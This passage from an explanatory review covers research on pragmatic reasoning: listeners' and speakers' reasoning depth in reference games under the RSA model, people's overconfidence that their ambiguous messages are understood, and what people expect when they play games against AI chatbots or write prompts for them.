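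In the first of their three experiments, Sikos and colleagues gave 1,098 listeners one trial each, spread over 24 kinds of scene and word. The literal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with listeners' choices, slightly but significantly better than RSA's 0.87. In the eight conditions where the models disagreed, the correlation was 0.84 for the literal model and 0.69 for RSA. Yet the 1,143 speakers were informative, and their choices had a correlation of 0.93 with RSA's predictions for speakers. For example, when they had to pick out a blue mitt next to a blue boot and a green boot, 94 percent used the word for its shape.

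That scene has the same structure as the worked game, with the blue boot as the blue square and the blue mitt as the blue circle. With equal priors and rationality 1, a level-2 listener should pick the blue boot with a probability of 0.60, whether the word is "blue" or "boot". These are the percentages of listeners who did so in scenes of this kind:

| Experiment | Colour word | Shape word |
|---|---|---|
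| 1: boots, mitts and similar objects | 49 | 46 |
| 2: boots and mitts | 64 | 45 |
| 2: circles and squares | 56 | 45 |
| 3: story about defusing a bomb | 61 | 37 |

Colour words came close to the prediction in three of the four rows, but shape words never did. The average over the whole table, weighted by the number of listeners, is 51 percent, about what guessing would give.

Sikos and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how people normally name things. "Boot" is a natural way to refer to an object, while "blue" on its own is a little odd, which may prompt the listener to wonder why the speaker said it. The basic RSA model treats the two words alike because each fits two objects. If they are right, people reason at level 2 mainly when the wording surprises them.

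Listeners also followed salience when it led to the worse guess. In some scenes they saw two identical blue boots and one blue mitt, and were given the word "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt would probably have said "mitt", so a boot is the better guess. But 79 percent chose the mitt, which was also the most popular choice when listeners couldn't understand the speaker.

### Why the experiments disagree

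The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Franke and Degen also rejected the view that nearly all listeners are at level 2. A literal model can match the average choice very well even if a minority of listeners reason further, and an experiment with one trial per person cannot identify that minority. The literal model may also include some reasoning about speakers. Sikos and colleagues point out that people who guess what an incomprehensible speaker meant may be thinking about what a speaker would want to mention.

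Even so, the one-shot listeners did worse. If 14 percent of them had solved the problem and the rest had guessed evenly, they would have averaged 57 percent rather than 51. One likely reason is that they had no chance to get used to the game. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, propose that people start with an easy way of reading messages and switch to harder ones only when experience gives them a reason to.

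They tested this with 149 people who learned after each trial whether they had been right. Between the first and last quarters of the game, accuracy rose from 63 to 74 percent on simple trials, but only from 56 to 59 percent on complex ones. Practice seems to help mostly with the easier inference, and is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Franke and Degen found no improvement over their 66 trials.

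Franke and Degen's listeners had another advantage because they began with four practice trials as speakers. Choosing messages themselves may have made them notice what else a speaker could have sent. They also saw the four permitted messages on every trial. Sikos and colleagues gave each person only one role. They mention switching roles as something to test in future.

The effect of incentives is harder to assess because both teams paid participants a flat fee, so a correct answer earned nothing extra. In their third experiment, Sikos and colleagues told people that they had to help disarm a bomb planted in their city. People rated this version more engaging than the ordinary game (88 versus 81 out of 100), but they did not reason any further. A cash prize might have worked better than a story, since higher rewards led Alaoui and Penta's players to reason more steps ahead in the 11–20 game.

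Speakers, too, may do well only when the alternatives are clear. Shen, Hofer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning*, had 1,460 people play a simplified version of the board game Codenames. The speaker chose an adjective to point the listener to two nouns from a small set, such as "empty" for "heart" and "phone". They found little evidence that speakers or listeners reasoned about each other in the way RSA describes. Listeners mostly relied on how often the words occur together in ordinary text. No word is simply true or false of an object here, so it is much harder to work out what a literal listener would do with each clue.

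### Why the best-fitting depth depends on the model

Researchers can also estimate depth by running the RSA equations for different numbers of steps and seeing which number best matches people's choices. Zaslavsky and colleagues did this with data from an earlier experiment by Vogel and colleagues, and got very different depths from two similar models.

Listeners in that experiment saw three faces, one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with a hat and glasses. On hearing "glasses", a level-2 listener should pick the face with glasses and a moustache, because a speaker who meant the other face with glasses could have said "hat". The standard RSA model fitted listeners' choices best after one round of reasoning (correlation 0.98), while a modified model fitted best after five (0.97). Each round adds a speaker and a listener, so the same people look like level-2 listeners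 in the standard model and level-10 listeners in the modified one.

The modification comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that studies how well a message can get through when the sender has to keep it short. The writer still prefers words that would work on the reader, but also leans towards words that the writer one round earlier used often across all the objects:

Wₙ(w | o) ∝ Wₙ₋₂(w) × exp(α × [ln Rₙ₋₁(o | w) − C(w)])

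The new term, Wₙ₋₂(w), is how often that earlier writer uses the word overall. In the worked game, the level-1 writer uses "blue" 28 percent of the time and "circle" 22 percent. When α is 1, the extra weight on "blue" exactly cancels what the next step of reasoning would have added. The level-4 reader then stays at 0.60, as does every later reader. Under this model, nobody could tell a level-2 reader from a level-10 reader by their choices in that game.

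Zaslavsky and colleagues also disproved the common assumption that further steps in the RSA model always make communication more successful. They showed that the steps increase a combination of two things:

G = H + α × E[V]

E[V] is the average usefulness of the writer's words, which is how well they get the point across minus the effort of writing them. H is the randomness of the writer's choices, which adds to G because choosing carefully also takes effort. If α is low, further steps of reasoning can increase G by making the writer more random, so the reader is right less often. In a simulation with α at 0.9 and words that fitted objects to varying degrees, more reasoning made communication worse.

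### Who reasons further

Mayn and Demberg gave 167 of their listeners two tests each of logical reasoning, theory of mind and working memory. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel. In one test of it, people explained the behaviour of characters in a Hemingway story, and in the other, they identified emotions from photographs of eyes. The reasoning tests used visual patterns and trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

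People with higher scores in reasoning and theory of mind chose the right object more often, and each score predicted accuracy after controlling for the other. The effects were modest. A one-unit rise in either score would take a listener from 62 percent correct to about 67 or 68. Working memory made no detectable difference, even when Mayn and Demberg left the other two abilities out of the analysis. This is a little surprising for a task that seems to require keeping several possibilities in mind, but the objects and messages stayed on the screen.

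The evidence is stronger for reasoning than for theory of mind. An earlier study, *Individual Differences in a Pragmatic Reference Game*, also found that abstract reasoning and the ability to resist a tempting answer mattered, but working memory did not. It found no effect of social and communicative abilities.

The link with reasoning tests may partly reflect how long people are willing to keep trying. Duff and colleagues measured persistence by timing how long people worked on unsolvable anagrams before giving up. More persistent people did better in the reference game. A listener who reads literally may therefore be capable of level-2 reasoning but not think the task is worth the effort. Economists have much the same difficulty telling whether a player who stops after two steps can't reason further or chooses not to.

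### How much depth the evidence supports

The evidence supports one step of reasoning by speakers. Most choose the more informative word when one is available, even in a single trial with no practice. But they could make the same choices without imagining a listener, by picking the word that fits the fewest objects.

Franke and Degen's complex condition for speakers tests whether people reason at level 3. A speaker might have to pick out a green monster in a red hat, next to a robot in a red hat and a green monster in a blue hat. Both "red hat" and "green monster" fit two objects, so a level-1 speaker can only guess. A level-3 speaker would realise that a level-2 listener will take "red hat" to mean the robot, because no other available message describes it, and so would send "green monster". Speakers chose the better message 53 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 48 percent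 from trials where neither message was better. The difference was not statistically clear, and only one of the 50 speakers seemed to reason at level 3.

The evidence supports a mixture of level-0 and level-2 listeners. With practice, between 14 and 40 percent solve the harder problems consistently, and others solve the easier ones. Level-2 reasoning is hard to detect in a single trial. None of these experiments shows whether some listeners reach level 4, because a level-4 listener would choose the same objects as a level-2 listener. Listeners also adjust to particular speakers as they get to know them, which a single trial cannot show.

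Reference games probably underestimate how often people understand implied meanings in ordinary conversation. Franke and Degen give the example of someone who says "I hurt my finger", which most people take to mean a finger other than the thumb. The inference depends on the fact that the speaker could have said "thumb", but a listener who has met many such sentences may no longer need to work it out. Mayn and Demberg suggest that logical reasoning matters mainly in new situations and people draw familiar inferences from habit. If so, a listener can understand a familiar hint without reasoning through it and still miss an unfamiliar one that depends on the same reasoning.

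## How well can speakers tell whether they will be understood?

People are poor judges of whether a listener will understand them. In experiments with ambiguous sentences, speakers overestimate how often they are understood, and their confidence gives only a weak hint of which attempts have failed. They make this mistake even when they know a sentence is ambiguous and are trying to convey one particular meaning. They do consider the listener, but they judge their words as someone who already knows what they mean.

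### Why one's own meaning is hard to set aside

The psychologist Boaz Keysar, who ran much of this research, begins *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication* (2008) with an example from his marriage. He and his wife were in a Jerusalem bookshop before Passover, near a table of Haggadahs, the text that families read at the Passover meal. She asked whether the meal would be all in Hebrew. They both knew that she didn't understand Hebrew, and she meant that they should buy an English copy. He said "Of course" and went on browsing, and she didn't speak to him for a couple of days.

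She was at level 3 on the ladder of readers and writers because she left something for him to infer. She was also right about what he knew, but she overestimated how strongly her question would suggest an English book to someone who wasn't already thinking of one.

People find it hard to set aside what they know when they judge what someone without that knowledge will think. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. It is probably one of the causes of the illusion of transparency, which is the belief that your intentions or feelings are plainer to others than they are.

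Keysar compares speakers to people who tap out the rhythm of a song for a listener to name. In an experiment by Elizabeth Newton, the tappers greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise the song. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocks. Speakers also hear their intended meaning in their own words. This illusion is harder to correct than a gap in the listener's knowledge, because a speaker whose sentence seems to have only one meaning has no reason to look for another.

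### Predicting whether a sentence got through

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested speakers' judgement by giving 40 pairs of people 16 ambiguous sentences. Twelve had an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", where either person might have the gun. The other four contained an ambiguous word, such as "letter" in a sentence about a typist reading without her glasses. The speaker in each pair knew about the ambiguity and tried to convey one meaning. After each sentence, the speaker turned away to avoid seeing the listener's reaction and guessed which meaning the listener had understood.

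Speakers thought they had been understood 72 percent of the time, but listeners actually understood them 61 percent of the time. Speakers thought they had succeeded in 46 percent of the cases where the listener misunderstood, and thought they had failed in only 12 percent of the cases where the listener understood.

The essay *Illusion of Transparency* gives the 46 percent as a share of the misunderstood sentences, which means that speakers who felt understood were wrong about a quarter of the time. That is a lot for people who knew exactly where the ambiguity lay. The University of Chicago's news office instead reported that speakers were wrong in nearly half of the cases where they thought they had succeeded, and Keysar later gave a similar figure, but that doesn't fit the totals.

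Most of the speakers overestimated their success. Only about a tenth judged it accurately, and a few underestimated it. Speakers overestimated more when the structure of a sentence was ambiguous than when a word was. Henly suggested that speakers realise intonation can't show which meaning of "letter" they intend, but think a pause or a stress can show who has the gun when the sentence structure leaves that unclear.

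Keysar and Henly then played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people and told them which meaning each speaker intended. These overhearers estimated a success rate of 56 percent, slightly below the true one, so knowing the intended meaning was not enough to make them as overconfident as the speakers. Keysar told the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, that the act of speaking must therefore be responsible. Speaking takes effort that might otherwise go into judging the result, he explained, and speakers know which cues they put in. He compared speakers to people who prefer lottery tickets with numbers they chose themselves.

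### Tone without a voice

Writing removes the pauses and stresses that speakers rely on, so writers should expect less success. In five experiments, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005, *Egocentrism over e-mail*) found that people overestimate how well they convey emotion and tone by email. In one comparison, which Keysar describes, people tried to convey a sarcastic or sincere message and guessed how the recipient would take it. They got the tone across much more often by voice than by email, but expected to do equally well in both.

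The last two of the five experiments suggest that writers have trouble setting aside their own perspective. Someone who means a line sarcastically "hears" it that way while typing, but the recipient sees only the words. Recipients were also overconfident, which the curse of knowledge explains less well because they didn't know what the writer meant.

### Listeners who do not know the language

In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) tested whether speakers become more cautious about assuming they will be understood when there is an obvious sign that communication will fail. They studied 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers. One person in each pair said 12 ambiguous phrases, trying to convey one of four possible meanings each time. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express suspicion of an affair, suspicion of a planned surprise, anger at someone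 who was half an hour late, or ordinary interest. The partners sat back to back and had incentives to succeed. After each phrase, the speaker judged whether the listener had picked the right meaning, and whether a listener who knew no Chinese could pick it from a recording.

Lau and colleagues then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. Guessing at random would give 25 percent correct. The table sets the estimates beside the results, in percentages:

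| Who estimated | Whose understanding | Estimate | Actual | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese speakers | Chinese listeners | 70 | 44 | 26 |
| Chinese speakers | American listeners | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Chinese listeners | their own | 85 | 44 | 41 |
| American listeners | their own | 65 | 35 | 30 |

The speakers lowered their estimate by 20 points to account for the Americans' ignorance of Chinese, but they started from a figure that was much too high. The listeners, who had no intended meaning of their own to set aside, were more overconfident than the speakers.

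The American result is less strange than it sounds, because these listeners saw the phrase and its four possible meanings in English and only had to match a tone of voice to a meaning. Bob Ladd made this point in a comment on *Illusions of understanding*, a post about the study on the linguistics blog Language Log. He said the experiment isolates intonation and similar cues, which people interpret a little better than chance.

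Besides being overconfident, people are poor at sensing when a particular message has been misunderstood. Lau and colleagues found only weak correlations between speakers' confidence and accuracy, at 0.23 when they judged Chinese listeners and 0.09 when they judged Americans. The correlations for the listeners' own confidence were also weak (0.17 and 0.15). In 61 percent of the exchanges in Chinese, both partners believed they had succeeded, but in about half of those the listener had picked the wrong meaning and neither partner had any reason to check.

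### How far do these results reach?

Part of the gap may come from how hard the tasks are. When people are unsure how well they have done, they tend to overestimate their results on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) accept that this could explain one of their results, in which native Spanish listeners were right about 42 percent of the time but thought they were right 89 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time, so these listeners also had far more room to overestimate their accuracy than to underestimate it.

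But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the gap can shrink when the task gets harder. In Lau and colleagues' experiment, the same speakers overestimated how much the Americans understood by less than they overestimated how much the Chinese listeners understood. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern among Italians, who overestimated their own understanding by 40 points when they listened to Spanish and by 28 points when they listened to a Chinese dialect, although they understood more of the Spanish. Familiarity with a language seems to raise confidence more than it raises understanding. Keysar and Henly's overhearers are further evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, since they judged the same hard sentences without overestimating.

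Another objection is that people rarely have to say sentences that researchers chose for their ambiguity. Keysar and Henly reply that speakers outside the laboratory would do worse, because nobody warns them that a sentence has two meanings. That is plausible, but those speakers also choose clearer words, and their listeners frown or ask what they mean. It is safer to treat these results as evidence that people misjudge ambiguous messages than as an estimate of how often ordinary talk fails.

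Real conversation doesn't always correct misunderstandings, though. Lau and colleagues describe a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 percent of patients, the arriving intern did not pick up what the departing intern considered the most important piece of information, yet the interns thought the handovers had gone well.

### Do speakers adapt to their audience?

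Psychologists use the term audience design for the way speakers fit their words to what a particular listener knows or can see. Speakers sometimes appear to do this when they are not adapting to the listener. Keysar reviews experiments in which speakers used intonation to separate two meanings whether or not the listener needed the help. In another experiment, doctors answering patients' questions used more technical language after the patient had used it, but they did so just as much when the technical terms came from a reference source the patient had never seen.

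Yet speakers do adapt in some conditions. Horton and Keysar found that people describing pictures for a partner relied more on context they shared with the partner than on context only they could see. The difference disappeared under time pressure. Speakers also notice some ambiguities more easily than others. They often say "the large bat" when two animal bats are in view, but they often just say "bat" for a baseball bat, even when an animal bat is beside it.

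Taking a turn as the listener also helps. Many of the experiments that found no audience design had one person speak throughout. In *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?*, partners took turns giving and following instructions to move objects around a grid, and speakers disambiguated more when the listener needed it. People who have just had to follow someone else's instructions may more easily notice what their own leave out.

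### Sharing the effort

In *The division of labor in communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) argue that neglecting the other person's perspective can be sensible, because considering it takes effort and two people who want the same result can share that effort. A speaker can say less when they expect the listener to be careful. Listeners can also think less about what the speaker knows if they expect the speaker to be thorough.

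They build this into the RSA model. Suppose a speaker describes an object to a listener who may be able to see other objects that the speaker can't. The speaker gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to the listener's possible view:

U = w × U(listener's view) + (1 − w) × U(own view)

U is the usefulness of a description. U(own view) is its usefulness if the listener sees only what the speaker sees, and U(listener's view) averages over the objects that might be hidden from the speaker. The speaker chooses the weight that gives the highest value of

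expected accuracy − β × w

where β is the cost of perspective-taking. If β is 0, full perspective-taking is best. If β is 0.1, the best weight is 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener.

The speaker's choice of words explains its number. In the simulation, a speaker with a very low weight says "the square". Above 0.235 it says "the blue square", and above 0.325 "the blue checked square", the fullest description available. Beyond that point, thinking more about the listener would take effort without changing what the speaker says.

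Hawkins and colleagues first tested whether speakers allow for things they can't see. In 83 pairs, the speaker typed a description of one object in a grid, and on some trials curtains hid two cells from the speaker but not from the listener. When the object was the only one of its shape in view, speakers used an average of 1.25 more words if there were curtains. A visible object of the same shape added only 0.56 words. The speakers' choices fitted a perspective-taking weight close to 1, probably because the task was easy enough that perspective-taking took little effort.

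A second experiment, with 116 pairs, revisited earlier work in which listeners had seemed self-centred. In that work, assistants reading from a script would ask for an object such as "the tape", meaning a cassette that both people could see, and listeners sometimes reached for a roll of tape that only they could see. Hawkins and colleagues found that listeners chose the hidden object 51 percent of the time with the scripted wording, but 20 percent of the time when speakers chose their own words. Those speakers said things like "the clear audio cassette tape", even though they could see only one tape. The listeners in the earlier work were therefore fairly reasonable to trust the speaker's wording, because the script left out detail that speakers normally add.

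Listeners also adjusted when the arrangement failed. Across both conditions, errors fell from 43 percent on the first critical trial to 30 percent on the fourth.

Saving effort explains well why people say less than they could, but it explains much less of their overconfidence. Someone who knowingly saves effort should expect to be misunderstood more often. Yet when Keysar and Henly asked speakers to predict their success, the predictions were too high. Perhaps predicting takes effort too, and speakers reduce it by judging the sentence from their own point of view. But then saving effort would itself produce the illusion that the account was supposed to explain.

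Trust in the listener explains Lau and colleagues' results even less well. The Chinese speakers had an incentive to succeed and knew that the Americans didn't understand Chinese. Listening carefully could not help the Americans hear a distinction that was absent from the speaker's voice.

People can also misjudge how much a partner will contribute. In *The closeness-communication bias* (2011), Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues had people convey particular meanings with ambiguous phrases. The speakers overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger, though couples sometimes communicated no better than strangers, according to UChicago News. The researchers suggest that people "let down their guard" with those they are close to. Speakers who do this leave more of the effort to their partner because of a mistaken belief about that partner.

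The two lines of research also differ in how much feedback people got. Hawkins and colleagues' pairs learned of each error at once and tried again. Keysar and Henly's speakers turned away after every sentence, and Lau and colleagues' procedure allowed no reply. Dividing the effort probably works well when people discover mistakes quickly, because each side can correct its view of the other. Otherwise, both sides can go on believing that the other has done enough.

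### What writers leave out

The details people omit are mostly those that seem obvious to them. Keysar cites experiments by Brown and Dell in which people told stories that included a stabbing. They mentioned the weapon more often when it was an ice pick than when it was a knife, and they mentioned the ice pick just as often to listeners who already knew about it. They were going by what seemed unusual to themselves, not by whether the listener would otherwise assume a knife.

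Speakers can usually leave out what seems obvious to them, because it tends to be obvious to the listener too. This fails when something seems obvious only because the speaker has been living with it. Suppose a tenant with a broken boiler emails a friend a letter to the landlord and asks for help with the spelling. After weeks of worrying about the lease, the tenant thinks the need for a gentle tone is obvious and doesn't mention it. The tenant is more likely to mention a small detail that came up only that morning, even if it matters less.

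Thinking harder about the friend may not show the tenant what the message leaves out. When the tenant imagines her reading it and asks, "What will she think I want?", the tenant can easily imagine a friend who already knows about the worry over the lease and so understands perfectly. Rereading the message has the same weakness, because the tenant fills in the missing part each time.

Speakers don't always find out that they were misunderstood. Someone who writes a request to a colleague or an AI assistant can't see whether the reader looks puzzled. Suppose a tenant asks a friend to fix a letter, meaning its angry tone, and the friend corrects only the spelling. The tenant may conclude that the friend thought the tone was fine. In Keysar's example, someone sincerely praises a film, a friend takes the praise as sarcasm, and they move on to other films without discovering the misunderstanding.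 People who don't learn of these failures can't use them to judge their next message better.

Keysar advises assuming that what you say is much less transparent than you think. This is good advice, but a warning alone doesn't solve the problem, since his own speakers were warned and still overestimated how well they would be understood. Another person's judgement may help more. The overhearers knew the intended meaning and still estimated the speakers' success fairly well, so a colleague who knows what you want may be able to tell whether your request conveys it, though this extrapolates from recorded speech to text. The recipient could also ask for clarification, but only if something seems unclear, and the Chinese listeners believed they had understood 85 percent of the time.

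## What do people assume about how an AI reasons and reads?

Many people who play a game against an AI expect it to reason further than other people would. It is less clear what they expect it to infer from a request. ChatGPT users spelled out less of what they wanted in 2025 than in 2023, perhaps because they trust it to fill in the rest or because they can easily retry a failed prompt. No published study seems to have asked users what they expect an assistant to infer and then checked what it actually infers.

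### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

A player's choice in a game depends on what they expect the others to do, so experimenters can study players' beliefs about their opponents by changing the opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) did this in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, using a game won by whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess. The 72 students, almost none of whom had studied economics, played in groups of three for a £3 prize. They played first against each other and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

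Students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against the chatbots. Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18 on average, while 38 percent guessed higher, by 7 on average. The overall drop is about as large as the one Agranov and colleagues found when undergraduates faced graduate students instead of each other.

Much of the drop came from students who guessed 0, the game's equilibrium. Three did so against people and eleven against the chatbots. Without the zeros, the averages were much closer, at 30.5 and 27.2.

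Barak and Costa-Gomes also identified the students who reasoned well in other tasks. These students guessed 0 in at least one two-player game, where 0 can never lose. They also found the winning number when they could see everyone else's, and chose in line with their own predictions about other students. Twelve of the 72 met all three criteria, and they were more likely than the rest to guess 0 against the chatbots. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. One implies that four of the eleven zeros came from this group, while the breakdown of students' explanations implies at least six.

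Six of the eleven students explained their choice of 0 by saying that the chatbots could reason their way to it, for instance because they would know similar tasks. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing 0, so that everyone would share the prize. This reason is odd, because all three players could share the prize by choosing any same number, and sharing gives each of them £1 instead of £3. But it suggests that some people expect an AI to cooperate even in a game that gives it no reason to.

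Barak and Costa-Gomes had put the question to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 in early 2024, and both chatbots guessed 50, the middle of the range. The students who expected the chatbots to play the equilibrium were wrong, but they won anyway. If one player guesses 0 and two guess 50, two-thirds of the average is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won, so a student who learned only that they had won would have had no reason to change their mind about the chatbots.

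The order of the games weakens the result a little. Every student played against people before chatbots, so some may have guessed lower the second time because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several versions before the relevant game against people. The average drop in those sessions was only 4 points, which could be chance. The share of zero guesses still rose from 6 to 17 percent, but that difference was not quite significant either.

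The two chatbots are also very old. No replication with newer models seems to have appeared, but newer models play differently. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites recent findings that more capable models reason towards the equilibrium and away from what people choose. Researchers at HSE University found that a language model chose numbers close to 0 against people at game theory conferences and much higher numbers against first-year undergraduates. The students were wrong about the chatbots they faced, but their expectation would be closer to the truth today, at least if the model treated its opponents as sophisticated.

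### What the description suggests

The instructions in that experiment called the chatbots "advanced", which may have encouraged students to expect clever play. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, tested how much such descriptions matter. They had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of an auction for 100 points. Two players kept raising the price, and both had to pay their final bid even though only the higher bidder won.

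Some people played against a person, and others against one of two AI systems. Ferraz and Houf also varied what they told people about the opponent without ever saying anything false. This let them separate the effect of the description from the effect of how the opponent played. With no description and a human opponent, the typical price was about 56 points. Compared with no description, these are the effects of telling people that the opponent was, or might be, of a certain kind:

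| Description of the opponent | Change in typical price (points) |
|---|---|
| "a human" | +6.7 |
| "AI trained to imitate humans" | +0.3 (no clear effect) |
| "an AI" | −3.2 (no clear effect) |
| "AI trained to play optimally" | −8.8 |

Calling the opponent an AI made no detectable difference alone, but people did respond to the claim that it would play optimally, mainly by raising their own bid less often when they were already ahead. The experiment shows that they treated such an opponent differently, but not what they believed it would do. It suggests that people have no single set of expectations about "AI". They may also expect different things from a "spell-checker" and a "writing partner", even if both use the same model.

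In another game, people hardly changed their strategies as AI opponents joined. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments in which more than 200 people each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. The first tournament had only human players, the second added a few language models, and the third had as many AI strategies as human ones. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people treated the models much like human competitors.

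That conclusion may go too far. In the guessing game, a player who expects cleverer opponents knows to guess lower. In the campaign game, clever opponents could divide their trips in many different ways, so a player might think the models were very good or very bad at the game and still not know what to change. The prizes, mostly popular science books, also gave people little reason to work out three separate strategies.

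### Capable, but not a careful speaker

An opponent that can reason its way to 0 may not be good at understanding hints. In conversation, people also have to believe that the other side chooses and reads words with them in mind, and their view of AI is more mixed here. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) describes an experiment by Mayn, Loy and Demberg in which people interpreted an ambiguous message. They drew fewer inferences from the choice of words when they thought the message came from ChatGPT than when they thought it came from an adult, yet they rated ChatGPT's ability to communicate highly.

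This is more surprising than Mayn and Demberg's finding that listeners stop drawing such inferences when a simple, literal program sends the messages, because people have no reason to ask why a speaker chose its words if they think it can't choose them carefully. The people in the ChatGPT experiment thought it could. Das and colleagues describe their attitude as "capable, but not cooperative". Irony seems to work similarly. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports that when a remark didn't fit the situation, people were more likely to call it a mistake, and less likely to call it irony, if they thought an AI had made it.

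People can still fill in what a machine leaves out when they have enough context. Das and colleagues had 114 people watch the readings from four drones and click on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about some of the problems to come. For half of them, a voice assistant named every problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low". For the others, it often left out what the briefing had already covered and said only "battery low".

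The people with the second assistant understood its shortened alerts almost as reliably as its full ones, with a difference of less than 3 percentage points. They clicked on the right reading about half a second sooner after the start of a short alert than after the start of a full one. But they took about 0.6 seconds longer when timed from the end of the alert, so they may have needed extra thought to work out what had been left out. They also noticed more problems overall than people who heard every alert in full, because the time saved let the assistant mention problems that the briefing had missed.

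This result conflicts with the ChatGPT experiment less than it seems to. Someone who already expects drone 3's battery to fail will think of drone 3 on hearing "battery low", without asking why the assistant chose those words. In the RSA model, even a level-0 reader does this, because the prior already favours drone 3. The drone experiment shows that people can combine a machine's words with what they know, but not that they think the machine leaves things out on purpose.

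In all of these experiments, the AI is the one speaking, but a user who types a request has to predict how the AI will interpret it. People's beliefs about how an AI speaks can differ from their beliefs about how it reads. For example, someone might think that a chatbot picks its own words carelessly but is very good at working out what other people mean. Researchers have mostly studied beliefs about how an AI reads by looking at how people word their requests.

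### How ChatGPT users changed their wording

In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that people had chosen to share publicly. For each request to carry out a task, they recorded whether the user had named the action. A user who writes "Translate the text below" has named it, but one who writes "Here is the song" has not, even if the earlier conversation makes it obvious that they want a translation.

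They also recorded whether each request was direct or indirect. A direct request is a command or a question asking for information. The indirect ones include statements ("I need this song translated"), polite questions ("Can you translate this song?"), fragments ("Essay about spring") and material that the user pasted in without any instruction. The figures are percentages:

| What the user did | Share of | 2023 | 2025 |
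|---|---|---|---|
| Named the action | all task requests | 62.9 | 48.0 |
| Named the action | task requests that open a conversation | 67.6 | 55.4 |
| Named the action | later task requests | 59.2 | 43.6 |
| Asked indirectly | all requests | 34.3 | 41.7 |
| Sent only a fragment or pasted material | all requests | 8.2 | 16.7 |
| Added "please", "thanks" or similar | all requests | 16.2 | 10.9 |

The opening prompts are the best evidence, because later ones such as "Try again" or "Do the same for the rest" can rely on what came before. Users named the action less often in both opening and later prompts, and this accounts for nearly all of the overall fall of 15 points. The larger share of later prompts in the 2025 sample explains less than one point.

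The 7-point rise in indirect requests combines two opposite trends. Polite questions such as "Can you translate this song?" count as indirect, although they name the action as clearly as a command does. These became less common, while fragments and pasted material doubled. The shift towards requests that leave out part of the instruction was therefore larger than 7 points.

Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to treat the system as good at working out what a short prompt implies. On the ladder, that would make more users level-3 writers.

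Šekrst and Karlić point out most of the limits of their data themselves. People may share conversations because they went well or were funny, so everyday prompts could look different. ChatGPT also had far more users in 2025 than in 2023, and if the newcomers write differently, the average could change without any individual changing their habits. Two AI models did the first round of labelling, and Šekrst and Karlić checked and corrected the labels, but they did not calculate how often human annotators agreed. Annotators could disagree because it can be hard to tell whether a prompt names an action or only implies it.

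### Customers, chatbots and robots

*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents and to chatbots, and found no significant difference in how clearly they stated their request or how much useful information they gave. Customers might have told chatbots less if they trusted an AI to fill in gaps. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness and 5.3 percent higher for grammar, and their vocabulary was very slightly richer.

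In this setting, people seem to have dropped the courtesies without leaving out more of the content. Customer service may be a special case, though, because a customer who wants a refund has to give the same facts to anyone. The data are also private, and the results depend on one model's scores.

Zhang and Yu suggest that customers write this way because they see a chatbot as less sensitive to manners or less able to understand nuance. Šekrst and Karlić say the prompts in their data are less polite and more fragmentary because users see the system as good at inference. The two teams attribute a similar style to nearly opposite beliefs, and neither asked users what they believed.

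Experiments in *Enabling Robots to Understand Indirect Speech Acts in Task-Based Interactions* (Briggs, Williams and Scheutz, 2017) showed that people also tend to phrase instructions to robots indirectly, especially in situations with established social conventions. Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) studied the same habit in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, using a robot that a person controlled from behind the scenes. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, cite that study as evidence that people make indirect requests to robots about as often as they do to other people.

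However, an indirect request does not always call for much inference. "Can you pass the salt?" is so common that listeners recognise it as a request from habit, and people may say it to a robot out of habit too. "This soup needs salt" requires more inference. Zhang and colleagues give an even harder example, in which someone at a desk tells a robot, "It's dark in here." In the evening, the person probably wants the lamp on, but in the early morning they may want the curtains open. Only the last two requests suggest that the speaker expects the robot to infer something, but a simple count of indirect requests treats all three the same.

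Experience can change how people talk to a robot. According to Zhang and colleagues, people in an earlier experiment, *Can you pass that tool?* (2025), moved from indirect to direct wording to make sure the robot understood them, and found this more mentally demanding. In effect, they switched from addressing a level-2 reader to addressing a literal one. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that people adjusted the other way, giving shorter explanations to robots they considered capable.

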